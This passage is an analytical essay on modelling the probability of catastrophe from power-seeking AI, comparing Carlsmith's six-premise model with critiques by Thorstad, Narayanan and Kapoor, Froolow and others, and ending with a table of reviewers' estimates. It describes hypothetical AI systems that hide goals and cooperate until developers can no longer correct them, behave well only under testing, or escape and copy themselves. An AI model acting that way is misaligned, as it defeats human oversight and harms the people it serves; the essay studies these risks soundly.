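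Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The argument needs the third and strongest claim, that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

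Garfinkel's review describes a misaligned system that does not seek power. Its trainers punish it for anything close to violence, and for using the only door marked FIRE EXIT in the training building. In a new building it still avoids violence but sometimes uses the fire exits, because it learned to avoid that one door, not fire exits in general. Carlsmith found the example useful. He suggested that goals of reaching certain outcomes may lead to power-seeking more readily than rules about what not to do, and said his report should have been clearer about this.

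The objection applies to different premises in different versions of the argument. In Thorstad's paraphrase, premise 3 says that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and premise 4 adds that some of the misaligned ones will seek power. Skeptics dispute the step from misalignment to power-seeking. In Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, premise 3 is already about systems that seek power in unintended ways. His structure therefore does not assume instrumental convergence, which is only an argument for giving premise 3 a probability as high as 40%. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence can give premise 3 a low probability without contradicting any of the steps.

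Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals. He cites an agent meant to water tomatoes that learned to put a bucket over its head so it could not see the dry ones. Another learned to collect keys as well as open chests, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. He thinks such cases fall far short of what the argument needs, which is a system that greatly underweights the harm of disempowering people or values some goal enough to outweigh it. Many of the examples also come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research.

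A model's statements are weak evidence of how it will act. A system could state that an action would be harmful and still take it to finish a task, so Thorstad's argument also requires that AI systems act on the reasons they can state. However, a system that harmed strangers to finish a task would not necessarily gather power for later use, which is mostly what Carlsmith's argument is about.

### What the theorems prove

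Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines two of these attempts, and his 2026 paper focuses on one of them, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021).

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent values later rewards less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. They define the power of a state s as

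Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in that state and V\*(s, γ) is the most the agent could collect by starting there and acting perfectly. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many possible goals.

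They then prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can either shut down for good or enter a room with nine states and settle in any one of them. If someone assigns ten different rewards to the ten states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a tenth of the time, so nine reward functions out of ten favour entering the room. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, by extension, agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

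Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. If this network has 81 states and the room still has nine, then by the same count nine out of ten reward functions favour Dreamland. Either developers can make AI safe by adding harmless states, or a sensible agent would regard counting sheep as much the same as being off. In the second case, the number of states is little guide to whether the agent will resist shutdown.

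The theorem also counts possible reward functions but does not show which ones training will produce. Thorstad illustrates this with his own values, which favour helping an old lady across the street and strongly oppose robbing her. If he could also commit blackmail, murder and many other crimes, most ways of reassigning his values among the options would favour a crime, but he would be no likelier to commit one. Garfinkel had made a similar point with a toy car. Turning on its engine opens up a vast number of routes, so most reward functions favour it. But if people give negative feedback whenever the engine starts, the car will quickly learn to leave it off. Allowing finer control of its speed multiplies the routes without making this harder to teach.

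The other theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), describes an agent that divides resources among regions of the universe. The agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to if they are useful elsewhere. This seems right, but skeptics and pessimists disagree about whether AI systems will be indifferent to the region where people live.

Carlsmith's main reply to Garfinkel is that training rewards behaviour, and a system may behave well for bad reasons. This reply does not depend on counting reward functions. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above all, realise that its developers would correct it if it acted on that goal, and cooperate until they could no longer stop it. Training would then reward the cooperation and leave the goal in place. Carlsmith would feel much better if he knew this would never happen. He also thinks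 developers can't simply train systems to avoid all power, because they will want systems to do some things that increase it, such as learning useful information.

Thorstad says that the argument needs more assumptions about how developers build AI systems, what the systems are able to learn and what environment they learn in. Carlsmith adds another factor in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he says the classic arguments lean heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. A model that spelled out the link might ask experts for the probability of each of these, given the ones before:

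- Training gives some system goals that extend beyond its immediate task.
- The system cares about those goals more than about the harm that taking power would do.
- It judges that an attempt to take power would succeed cheaply enough to be worth it.
- Its developers do not detect any of this before they deploy it.

Both sides could fill in this list of conditions, so the dispute about instrumental convergence can become parametric. But because the conditions must all hold, the pessimists' warning about multi-stage estimates would apply here too, and the model would need an OR gate for systems that seize power out of habit or recklessness.

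### Society as a safeguard

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a causal chain from AI capability to power to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from becoming powerful, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems behave. They themselves have little faith in alignment as the main defence, and want to prevent capable systems from becoming powerful.

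Narayanan and Kapoor think this is feasible because organisations adopt technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. After Edison opened his first power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail in those minor roles. Even a system that got further would face access limits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

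Carlsmith considers how society responds only as a reason for his probabilities on premises 4 and 5. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a separate node for how much access and authority organisations give to AI, with values that change over time as failures lead to new rules. They would also want different values for different industries, because they think a car company faces consequences for a crash much sooner than a social media company does for harming its users. Carlsmith could probably accept this larger model, since he already thinks people might well correct early failures, but he would dispute how reliably they do it.

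Deception is the weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Testing a system in minor roles is a good filter only if the system behaves the same way in important ones. If it can tell when people are testing it, a good result may show only that it behaves well during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it, but they also acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

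Granting access step by step also works only if systems get no more access than people decide to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a scenario in which an AI agent escapes the control of some little-known company and copies itself. They answer that better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure, already needed against human attackers, would also protect against a misaligned system. Premise 5 depends partly on whether these defences would stop a much more capable system.

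Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, where competition between states might override the caution they rely on. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reports an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. It is unclear whether a human is in control if the executive signs whatever the system recommends. Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about gradual disempowerment, would probably say no. Neither side could estimate a node for human control without a definition that settles this case.

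### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to estimating these risks for policymakers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They say that no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from a physical theory and the frequency of smaller impacts, but they say there is no such theory of technology and governance. They call estimates based on personal judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". They report that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled forecasters. An expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least 100 times the estimate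 of a forecaster at the 25th percentile.

A good track record wouldn't settle which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never go below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher under a common scoring rule. Comparing them on the same events would take roughly a hundred thousand, which is still impractical. The rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side.

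This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement. It applies to low estimates too, since someone who enters 0.01% has no more past cases to rely on than Carlsmith has. The instructions to Carlsmith's reviewers asked only for a loose sense of each reviewer's opinion, and explained that even rough probabilities were more useful than words such as "plausible". A footnote suggested interpreting a probability as a choice between bets. On that view, the numbers make opinions easier to compare, whether or not they are accurate.

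Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions, but they think governments should instead prefer policies that help across many possible futures, such as better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that some measures involve a trade-off. Making powerful AI widely available, for example, would reduce the concentration of power if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now. That advice makes sense only if uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, so it still depends on a judgement of likelihood, although they don't give a number.

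Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability can combine. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but the asteroid was either on course or not, and more observations settled the question. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the same sense, because the true risk may be zero and research could show this. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, will report 5%. So will an expert who is sure that the danger is real but thinks people have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

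### What a near-zero answer hides

Three skeptics could each enter 0.1% for premise 3, keep Carlsmith's other numbers, and get a total of about 0.013%, or one in 8,000, for different reasons. The first expects large networks of narrow models and hardly any unified planners with objectives. The second expects unified planners but thinks ordinary training will make them averse to taking power. The third thinks organisations will give AI so little authority that it never meets a situation in which seeking power would benefit it.

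New evidence should affect the three skeptics differently. If companies began replacing networks of models with single long-running agents, the first skeptic would have reason to reconsider, while the second might not. Experiments in which trained systems hid their goals would trouble the second skeptic most. The third would worry more about companies giving AI control of their finances. Someone who saw only the three identical answers could not predict these reactions or know which research might resolve the disagreement.

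A skeptic who thinks the probabilities are meaningless can only answer honestly by leaving them blank. If the modeller treats a blank as zero, the whole product becomes zero, and a refusal to estimate turns into complete confidence in survival. If the modeller leaves the skeptic out, the average covers only reviewers who were willing to answer.

Entering a very low number also takes more confidence than the objections usually justify. Suppose a skeptic agrees that premise 3 would deserve 40% if the argument for instrumental convergence were sound. To enter 0.1%, they must give that argument at most a 1 in 400 chance of being sound, even if they are certain that premise 3 is false otherwise. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish it, but to reach 0.1% he also needs a reason to think it was very unlikely to begin with. He does offer one, arguing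 that even fairly imperfect moral learning should be enough to teach a superintelligence not to disempower humanity. Someone who found that only 90% convincing, and otherwise agreed with Carlsmith, would enter about 4% for premise 3.

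## How structure changes the answer

Pessimists think Carlsmith's model leaves out routes to catastrophe, and skeptics think it takes doubtful steps for granted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that researchers disagree about both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of the key parameters. The effect of structure is easiest to see when the numbers stay fixed and only the rule that combines them changes.

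If six independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, they can turn out in 64 equally likely ways. If catastrophe requires all six, it happens in only one of those ways, or 1.6% of the time. If any one condition is enough, it happens in 63 of them, or 98.4% of the time. An expert who had no idea about any of the conditions could write 50% in every blank, and the model's structure alone would determine whether the resulting estimate was very low or very high.

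A modeller could also choose a rule between these two. If catastrophe needs at least three of the six conditions, as it might when harms pile up until society can't cope, the chance is 65.6%.

Carlsmith's premises don't belong under an OR gate, because a premise such as strong incentives to build APS systems doesn't disempower anyone by itself. A serious disjunctive model lists different events, each of which could cause catastrophe alone. Soares does this when he lists what must go right for humanity to survive, since any one failure would be enough. Rival models therefore differ in their events and numbers as well as their gates, and the gap between 1.6% and 98.4% shows only how much the choice of gate can change the result.

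### Rewording the premises

Negating every premise can't change the probability of catastrophe, even though it also turns an AND into an OR. "Catastrophe happens if all six premises are true" becomes "humanity avoids this catastrophe if at least one premise is false". In both versions, the catastrophe is the single combination in which all six premises are true.

Carlsmith's credences, for example, give a 35% chance that premise 1 fails and a 13% chance that premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails. The chances that the first failure comes at premise 3, 4, 5 or 6 are 31.2%, 7.3%, 8.1% and 0.3%, respectively. These six chances add up to 94.9%, which leaves 5.1%, the same result as multiplying the six credences.

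An expert's answers may still change with the wording. Suppose an expert gives 40% to "alignment is much harder" and, on another day, 50% to "alignment is not much harder". These answers are incompatible, and Carlsmith's total would be 5.1% with the first and 6.4% with the second. The error is in the expert's answers, and the modeller can find it by asking both questions.

Counting different outcomes as catastrophes changes the structure. Thomas Larsen thought humanity could still be in danger if alignment turned out to be easy, so he would move some of that 31.2% out of the safe outcomes, regardless of the wording.

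### Steps that depend on each other

If six independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 1.6%. Suppose the conditions share a cause, such as how competent the world's institutions are, and there is a 50% chance that institutions are bad. Each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding if institutions are bad and a 10% chance if they are good. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now 26.6%.

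| Rule for catastrophe | Independent conditions | Conditions with the shared cause | Conditions that always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six must hold | 1.6% | 26.6% | 50% |
| At least three must hold | 65.6% | 50.7% | 50% |
| Any one is enough | 98.4% | 73.4% | 50% |

Positive dependence between the conditions raises the conjunctive answer and lowers the disjunctive one. If the conditions always occur together, they act as a single condition, and both gates give the same answer.

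Carlsmith's conditional credences can handle all of this in principle. An expert who believed in the shared cause above would enter 50% for the first condition, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest. The credences rise because the first two conditions, if met, would be strong evidence that institutions are bad. These numbers multiply to 26.6%. An expert who forgot the conditioning and entered 50% six times would get an answer 17 times too low.

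### An extra route

Dependence between whole routes to catastrophe matters less when there are only a few unlikely ones. Adding a second route with a 10% chance of catastrophe to Carlsmith's chain gives a total of about 15%, whether the two are independent or mutually exclusive. The total is lowest, at 10%, if the chain leads to catastrophe only when the other route does too.

The more routes to catastrophe a model includes, the more it matters whether they are independent. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of catastrophe, but if all ten depend on the same failure and always occur together, the chance is 5%. Someone who says that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive therefore has to argue both that there are several routes and that they are separate.

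The modeller may also have missed a route or made some other mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculated probability of a disaster holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may contain an error. If the chance of such an error is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide to the true risk. They used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

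Allowing for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure changes low estimates much more than high ones. The skeptics who entered 0.1% for premise 3 got a total of about 0.013%. Suppose one of them gives a 5% chance that the structure is wrong, and thinks the risk would be 10% in that case. Their overall estimate rises to about 0.5%, some 40 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the structure is wrong. The same allowance raises Carlsmith's 5.1% only to about 5.4%.

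### Uncertainty about the probabilities

Carlsmith gives a single estimate of 40% for premise 3, but a reader might think 10% or 80% would also be reasonable. This uncertainty about what the probability should be is called second-order uncertainty. Whether it should change the estimate became a separate dispute.

In a model with two steps, each step might have a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. An expert who ignored this spread would enter 50% for each step and get 25%. With the spread, the product has four equally likely values: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is only 9%. The median is low because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at the other.

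Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, applied this idea to AI in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022). He borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there ought to be many. He surveyed 42 readers of forums and a blog where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them for the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI.

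Froolow then simulated 5,000 experts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together. More than half of the products were below 3%, though about 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability. This gave 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from the same survey when the spread in answers was ignored.

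Martin, Chrisman and Englander replied in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's model. They took Carlsmith's own six credences and put a widening spread around each of them. The median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%, and it would have kept falling with more spread. But the mean barely moved, for a reason that follows from the definition of covariance. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

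E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, measures how far x and y rise and fall together. If the inputs are independent the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the spreads are. The mean did drop slightly in their simulation, because they held the median of each input fixed instead of its mean. When they held the means fixed, the small drop disappeared.

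The direction of the median's shift depends on which outcome requires every step to happen. If humanity survives only by solving several problems, the product is the chance of survival, so adding spread lowers the median chance of survival and raises that of catastrophe. In the two-step example, if survival needs both steps, the chance of catastrophe is 75% without the spread. With it, the median is 91% and the mean is still 75%. It would be very strange if learning that one's guesses were uncertain made the world safer under one description and more dangerous under another.

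Martin, Chrisman and Englander call this a framing effect, but negating Carlsmith's premises is not enough to produce it. If the probability of premise 3 could be 10% or 80%, the probability that it fails could be 90% or 20%, so every total, and therefore the median, stays the same. The median moves the other way only in a model with a different structure, where survival requires several things at once.

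### Which average answers the question

The mean is the right statistic for estimating how likely catastrophe is. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other was drawn from a box in which half the coins land heads 2% of the time and half land heads 98% of the time. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, depending on which coin was drawn, so the mean is 25% and the ticket is worth $25. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and someone who relied on it would turn down the ticket at $20. A commenter on Froolow's essay used a similar example to object to his 1.6% estimate.

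The Fermi paradox concerns the chance that there are no other civilisations within reach, and a wide spread in the inputs makes very low numbers of civilisations more likely. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but the chance of none would be one half. In Carlsmith's model, by contrast, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability of catastrophe, and the overall chance of catastrophe is its average.

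Froolow stressed the spread partly for practical reasons. He thought funders should plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spend much more on finding out which they are in. That advice does not depend on the 1.6%. Research that could tell a 1% risk from a 49% risk is worth more to an expert who thinks the risk is one or the other than to someone who is sure it is 25%. Froolow also looked for the question that best separated his low-risk and high-risk simulations, and suggested it was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower humanity.

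His simulation also had a flaw that affects the mean. It mixed different people's answers, which treated each person's view on one step as unrelated to their view on the next. A commenter gave the example of two experts, Aida, who gives 10% to each of six steps, and Bjorn, who gives 99% to each. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. If they are equally credible and their disagreement comes from one underlying difference, the average is 47%. Drawing each step at random from either expert gives a mean of 2.6% instead, because most of the simulated experts combine some of Aida's low estimates with some of Bjorn's high ones.

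Froolow called correlation between answers the strongest argument against his method as applied to AI. The answers in his survey did correlate, mostly within the questions about alignment. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gave a simple mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when he mixed answers from different respondents. Some respondents had left gaps, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. He judged that an error of about half was not fatal when the estimates differed by factors of ten. But this error accounts for most of the change that matters for the chance of catastrophe. Most of the remaining fall, from 9.6% to 1.6%, comes from using the geometric mean of odds instead of the simple mean.

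Recent models of AI risk report a distribution of estimates as well as a single figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) simulates nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability and plots a distribution of the average yearly risk for each. The distributions flatten as AI becomes more capable, because the experts allow for more extreme outcomes. The paper also finds that no single one of the model's four factors would remove most of the uncertainty if it were known. These distributions reflect doubts about the numbers that experts entered, but not the possibility that the model is missing a fifth factor.

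### A race between outcomes

Froolow changed the structure in a second essay, *The Race to the End of Humanity* (2023). He complained that people who discuss AI risk put much more effort into refining the numbers than into questioning the models, and that Carlsmith's was the only published structure he could find. His example of a neglected assumption was time, because Carlsmith's model covers whether misaligned AI will get through all the steps to catastrophe, but not whether it will do so before something else ends the race.

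In Froolow's model, three processes run side by side. The first is Carlsmith's sequence of steps, with a delay between each step and the next. The second is the search for a solution to alignment so complete that the risk of out-of-control AI falls to zero. The third covers other disasters, such as an asteroid, a pandemic, a permanent world dictatorship or people deliberately using AI for mass killing. Whichever process finishes first decides the outcome. Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its average from his survey and drew only the dates at random, so that any change in the result would come from the timing. He also assumed that someone invents AI before 2070.

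His respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if AI is invented, of which 9.7 percentage points came from out-of-control AI. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how he asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would be solved three to six years too late.

But events that usually happen in one order can sometimes happen in the other. Suppose that catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and that alignment is equally likely to be solved in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The median dates are 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, yet alignment is solved first in three of the nine combinations. If solving alignment first always prevents the catastrophe, the risk falls by a third.

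Froolow's result was similar. His model gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI without the race and 6.7% with it. In one passage of the essay he calls this an increase of about 30%, but it is a decrease of about a third. Part of the decrease came from other disasters happening first. Inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, since researchers had longer to work on alignment.

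This shows that a neglected structural assumption can matter as much as a large dispute over one of the premises. The direction of the change is less informative, because Froolow added two events that could interrupt the sequence of steps leading to catastrophe, and such events can only lower the estimate. He did not add anything that becomes more dangerous with time, such as a growing number of developers able to build a misaligned system.

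Froolow's model may also subtract the chance of solving alignment from the risk twice. He meant the alignment step in Carlsmith's sequence to cover only the possibility that alignment is trivially easy, and the race to cover the possibility that it is hard but achievable. But his respondents may not have divided the question that way, and may already have allowed for researchers solving alignment in time when they gave a probability of catastrophe.

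Froolow listed several weaknesses in his work. Some of his survey questions were ambiguous, and he did not ask respondents about catastrophe by 2070. When respondents gave no date for alignment, he took this to mean they thought it was impossible. His model assumes that researchers solve alignment in one step and that they are short of time rather than money or expertise. It also leaves out the possibility that governments speed up research as the danger becomes clearer. He claimed only that his model suited a question about a date better than Carlsmith's, which avoids some of these mistakes by being more abstract.

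### Counting the ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, all philosophers, start from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe two premises that together imply doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four ways in which a premise could fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
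- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into AI that powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply together the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

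The table gives their examples. The first four columns of numbers show the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
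| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factof nine on the chance that each layer fails, and so by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues argue that putting the risk below 5% requires a lot of confidence. To get the risk that low, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must think that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time if neither plateau happened.

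Like Carlsmith's model, the one by Cappelen and colleagues is arithmetically conjunctive, because destruction requires every layer to fail. But Carlsmith counts every future that lacks a step to catastrophe as survival, while Cappelen and colleagues count every future outside their four survival stories as destruction. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore too low if he missed a route to catastrophe, and theirs is too high if they missed a way to survive.

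In a commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung says that listing the ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk and listing the ways to survive gives an upper bound. His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding a catch-all story for everything else would not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. A scenario that technically fits under one of the headings is still left out of the estimate if the expert did not have it in mind when choosing a number.

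These are bounds only if the numbers in the blanks are right, since an overconfident pessimist can fill in Carlsmith's form and get a "lower bound" of 90%. They are still useful as a check, because if someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their two sets of answers is wrong.

In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the many-systems world as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

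In Cappelen and colleagues' own example, though, adding the fifth story lowers a moderate optimist's probability that humanity is destroyed from 6.25% to 3.1%, if the optimist gives it 50% like the others. That is below the 5% they call significant. If the fifth story has only a 10% chance of saving humanity once the other four have failed, the probability is 5.6%. They give three reasons to think the chance is low: the AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, misaligned systems might destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, and aligned systems might be weaker because alignment reduces some of their abilities.

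The 50% entries also make the answer depend on where the modeller divides the question, so they are not a neutral way to express ignorance. Someone who gives 50% to each of the two original premises gets a 25% chance of destruction. Splitting each premise's failure into two stories makes four layers, and giving 50% to each lowers the chance to 6.25%. Treating the five final outcomes, destruction and four kinds of survival, as equally likely gives 20%. All three estimates express the same ignorance about the future, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

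Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a philosophical commentary on the paper, argues that for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears because of how the layers are related. He uses the model to illustrate the limits of "linear" models of risk. He also distinguishes risk, where someone can put probabilities on the outcomes, from two kinds of uncertainty that affect any estimate of doom. State-space uncertainty is, roughly, not knowing which futures are possible. Option uncertainty is not knowing what would follow from the choices people could make. Changing one of the model's four numbers does not represent either kind.

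### The shape of a curve

A model's structure also includes the form of its equations. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI companies building superhuman programmers in 2027. Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, worked on the models behind that date. One of them extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

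The critic titotal, who had also commented on Soares's list, argued that this choice largely determined the result. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, so the curve reaches infinitely long tasks by a certain date. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, the whole series takes 60 months. The table compares this curve with a steady doubling every six months, for an AI system that has to reach tasks of one working month.

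| Longest task the AI can do at the start | Doubling time stays at six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 32 months |
| One minute | 80 months | 45 months |
| One second | 115 months | 52 months |

These inputs are made up, but they show what the critics meant. Starting from one second instead of one hour, a 3,600-fold difference, delays the result by almost six years on the steady curve but only 20 months on the bending curve, so the starting point hardly matters once the bending curve is assumed.

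Lifland and his colleagues used a bending curve because they thought later doublings might need fewer new skills. People who can do a one-month task can probably learn to do a two-month task more easily than people who can do a one-day task can learn to do a two-day one. The critics replied that this was weak support for an assumption that determined so much of the forecast, and that more than one curve fit the past data.

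The dispute over whether doubling times stay steady or shrink can become parametric fairly easily. A steady doubling time is the special case in which each doubling takes 0% less time than the last, so both sides could use one equation and enter different percentages. However, the percentage has an enormous effect on the predicted date, and a few years of measurements can't distinguish well between 0% and 10%.

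## What experts do with a model they reject

Some of the experts asked to fill in a model will think its structure is wrong. Carlsmith's six premises are a good case for studying what these experts do, because two groups filled them in and most of the individual answers are public. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report from 13 people, starting in 2021. In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave almost the same questionnaire to 21 of its superforecasters, people who had forecast unusually well in earlier tournaments.

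### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy's reviewers included philosophers, forecasters, AI safety researchers, a software engineer on an AI research team, an academic computer scientist and an economist who studies AI. They read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and answered a list of questions, which began by asking whether the project made sense to them, how they would summarise the argument and what they found unconvincing. They then went through the premises in order, commenting on Carlsmith's framing or his reasons before giving a rough probability for each. Their probabilities went into a spreadsheet, separate from their written objections.

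The economist declined to make the review public, which leaves twelve reviews. The table gives each reviewer's probabilities in percent, with a brief note on their objections. The total is the reviewer's own overall figure, which need not equal the product of the six probabilities.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | People can usually correct bad systems |
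| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | "Planning" and "objectives" are unclear |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | Useful warnings may never come |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | Aligned AI could balance misaligned AI |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | Premises should describe how people win |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | Early failures need their own premise |
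| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for premises 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77 | Survival needs many things to go right |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | People will avoid large failures |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | Weak case for instrumental convergence |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | blank | 2 | Building such AI requires understanding its goals |
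| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | Argument is too detailed |
| Computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | blank | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 | Misuse and misalignment are linked |

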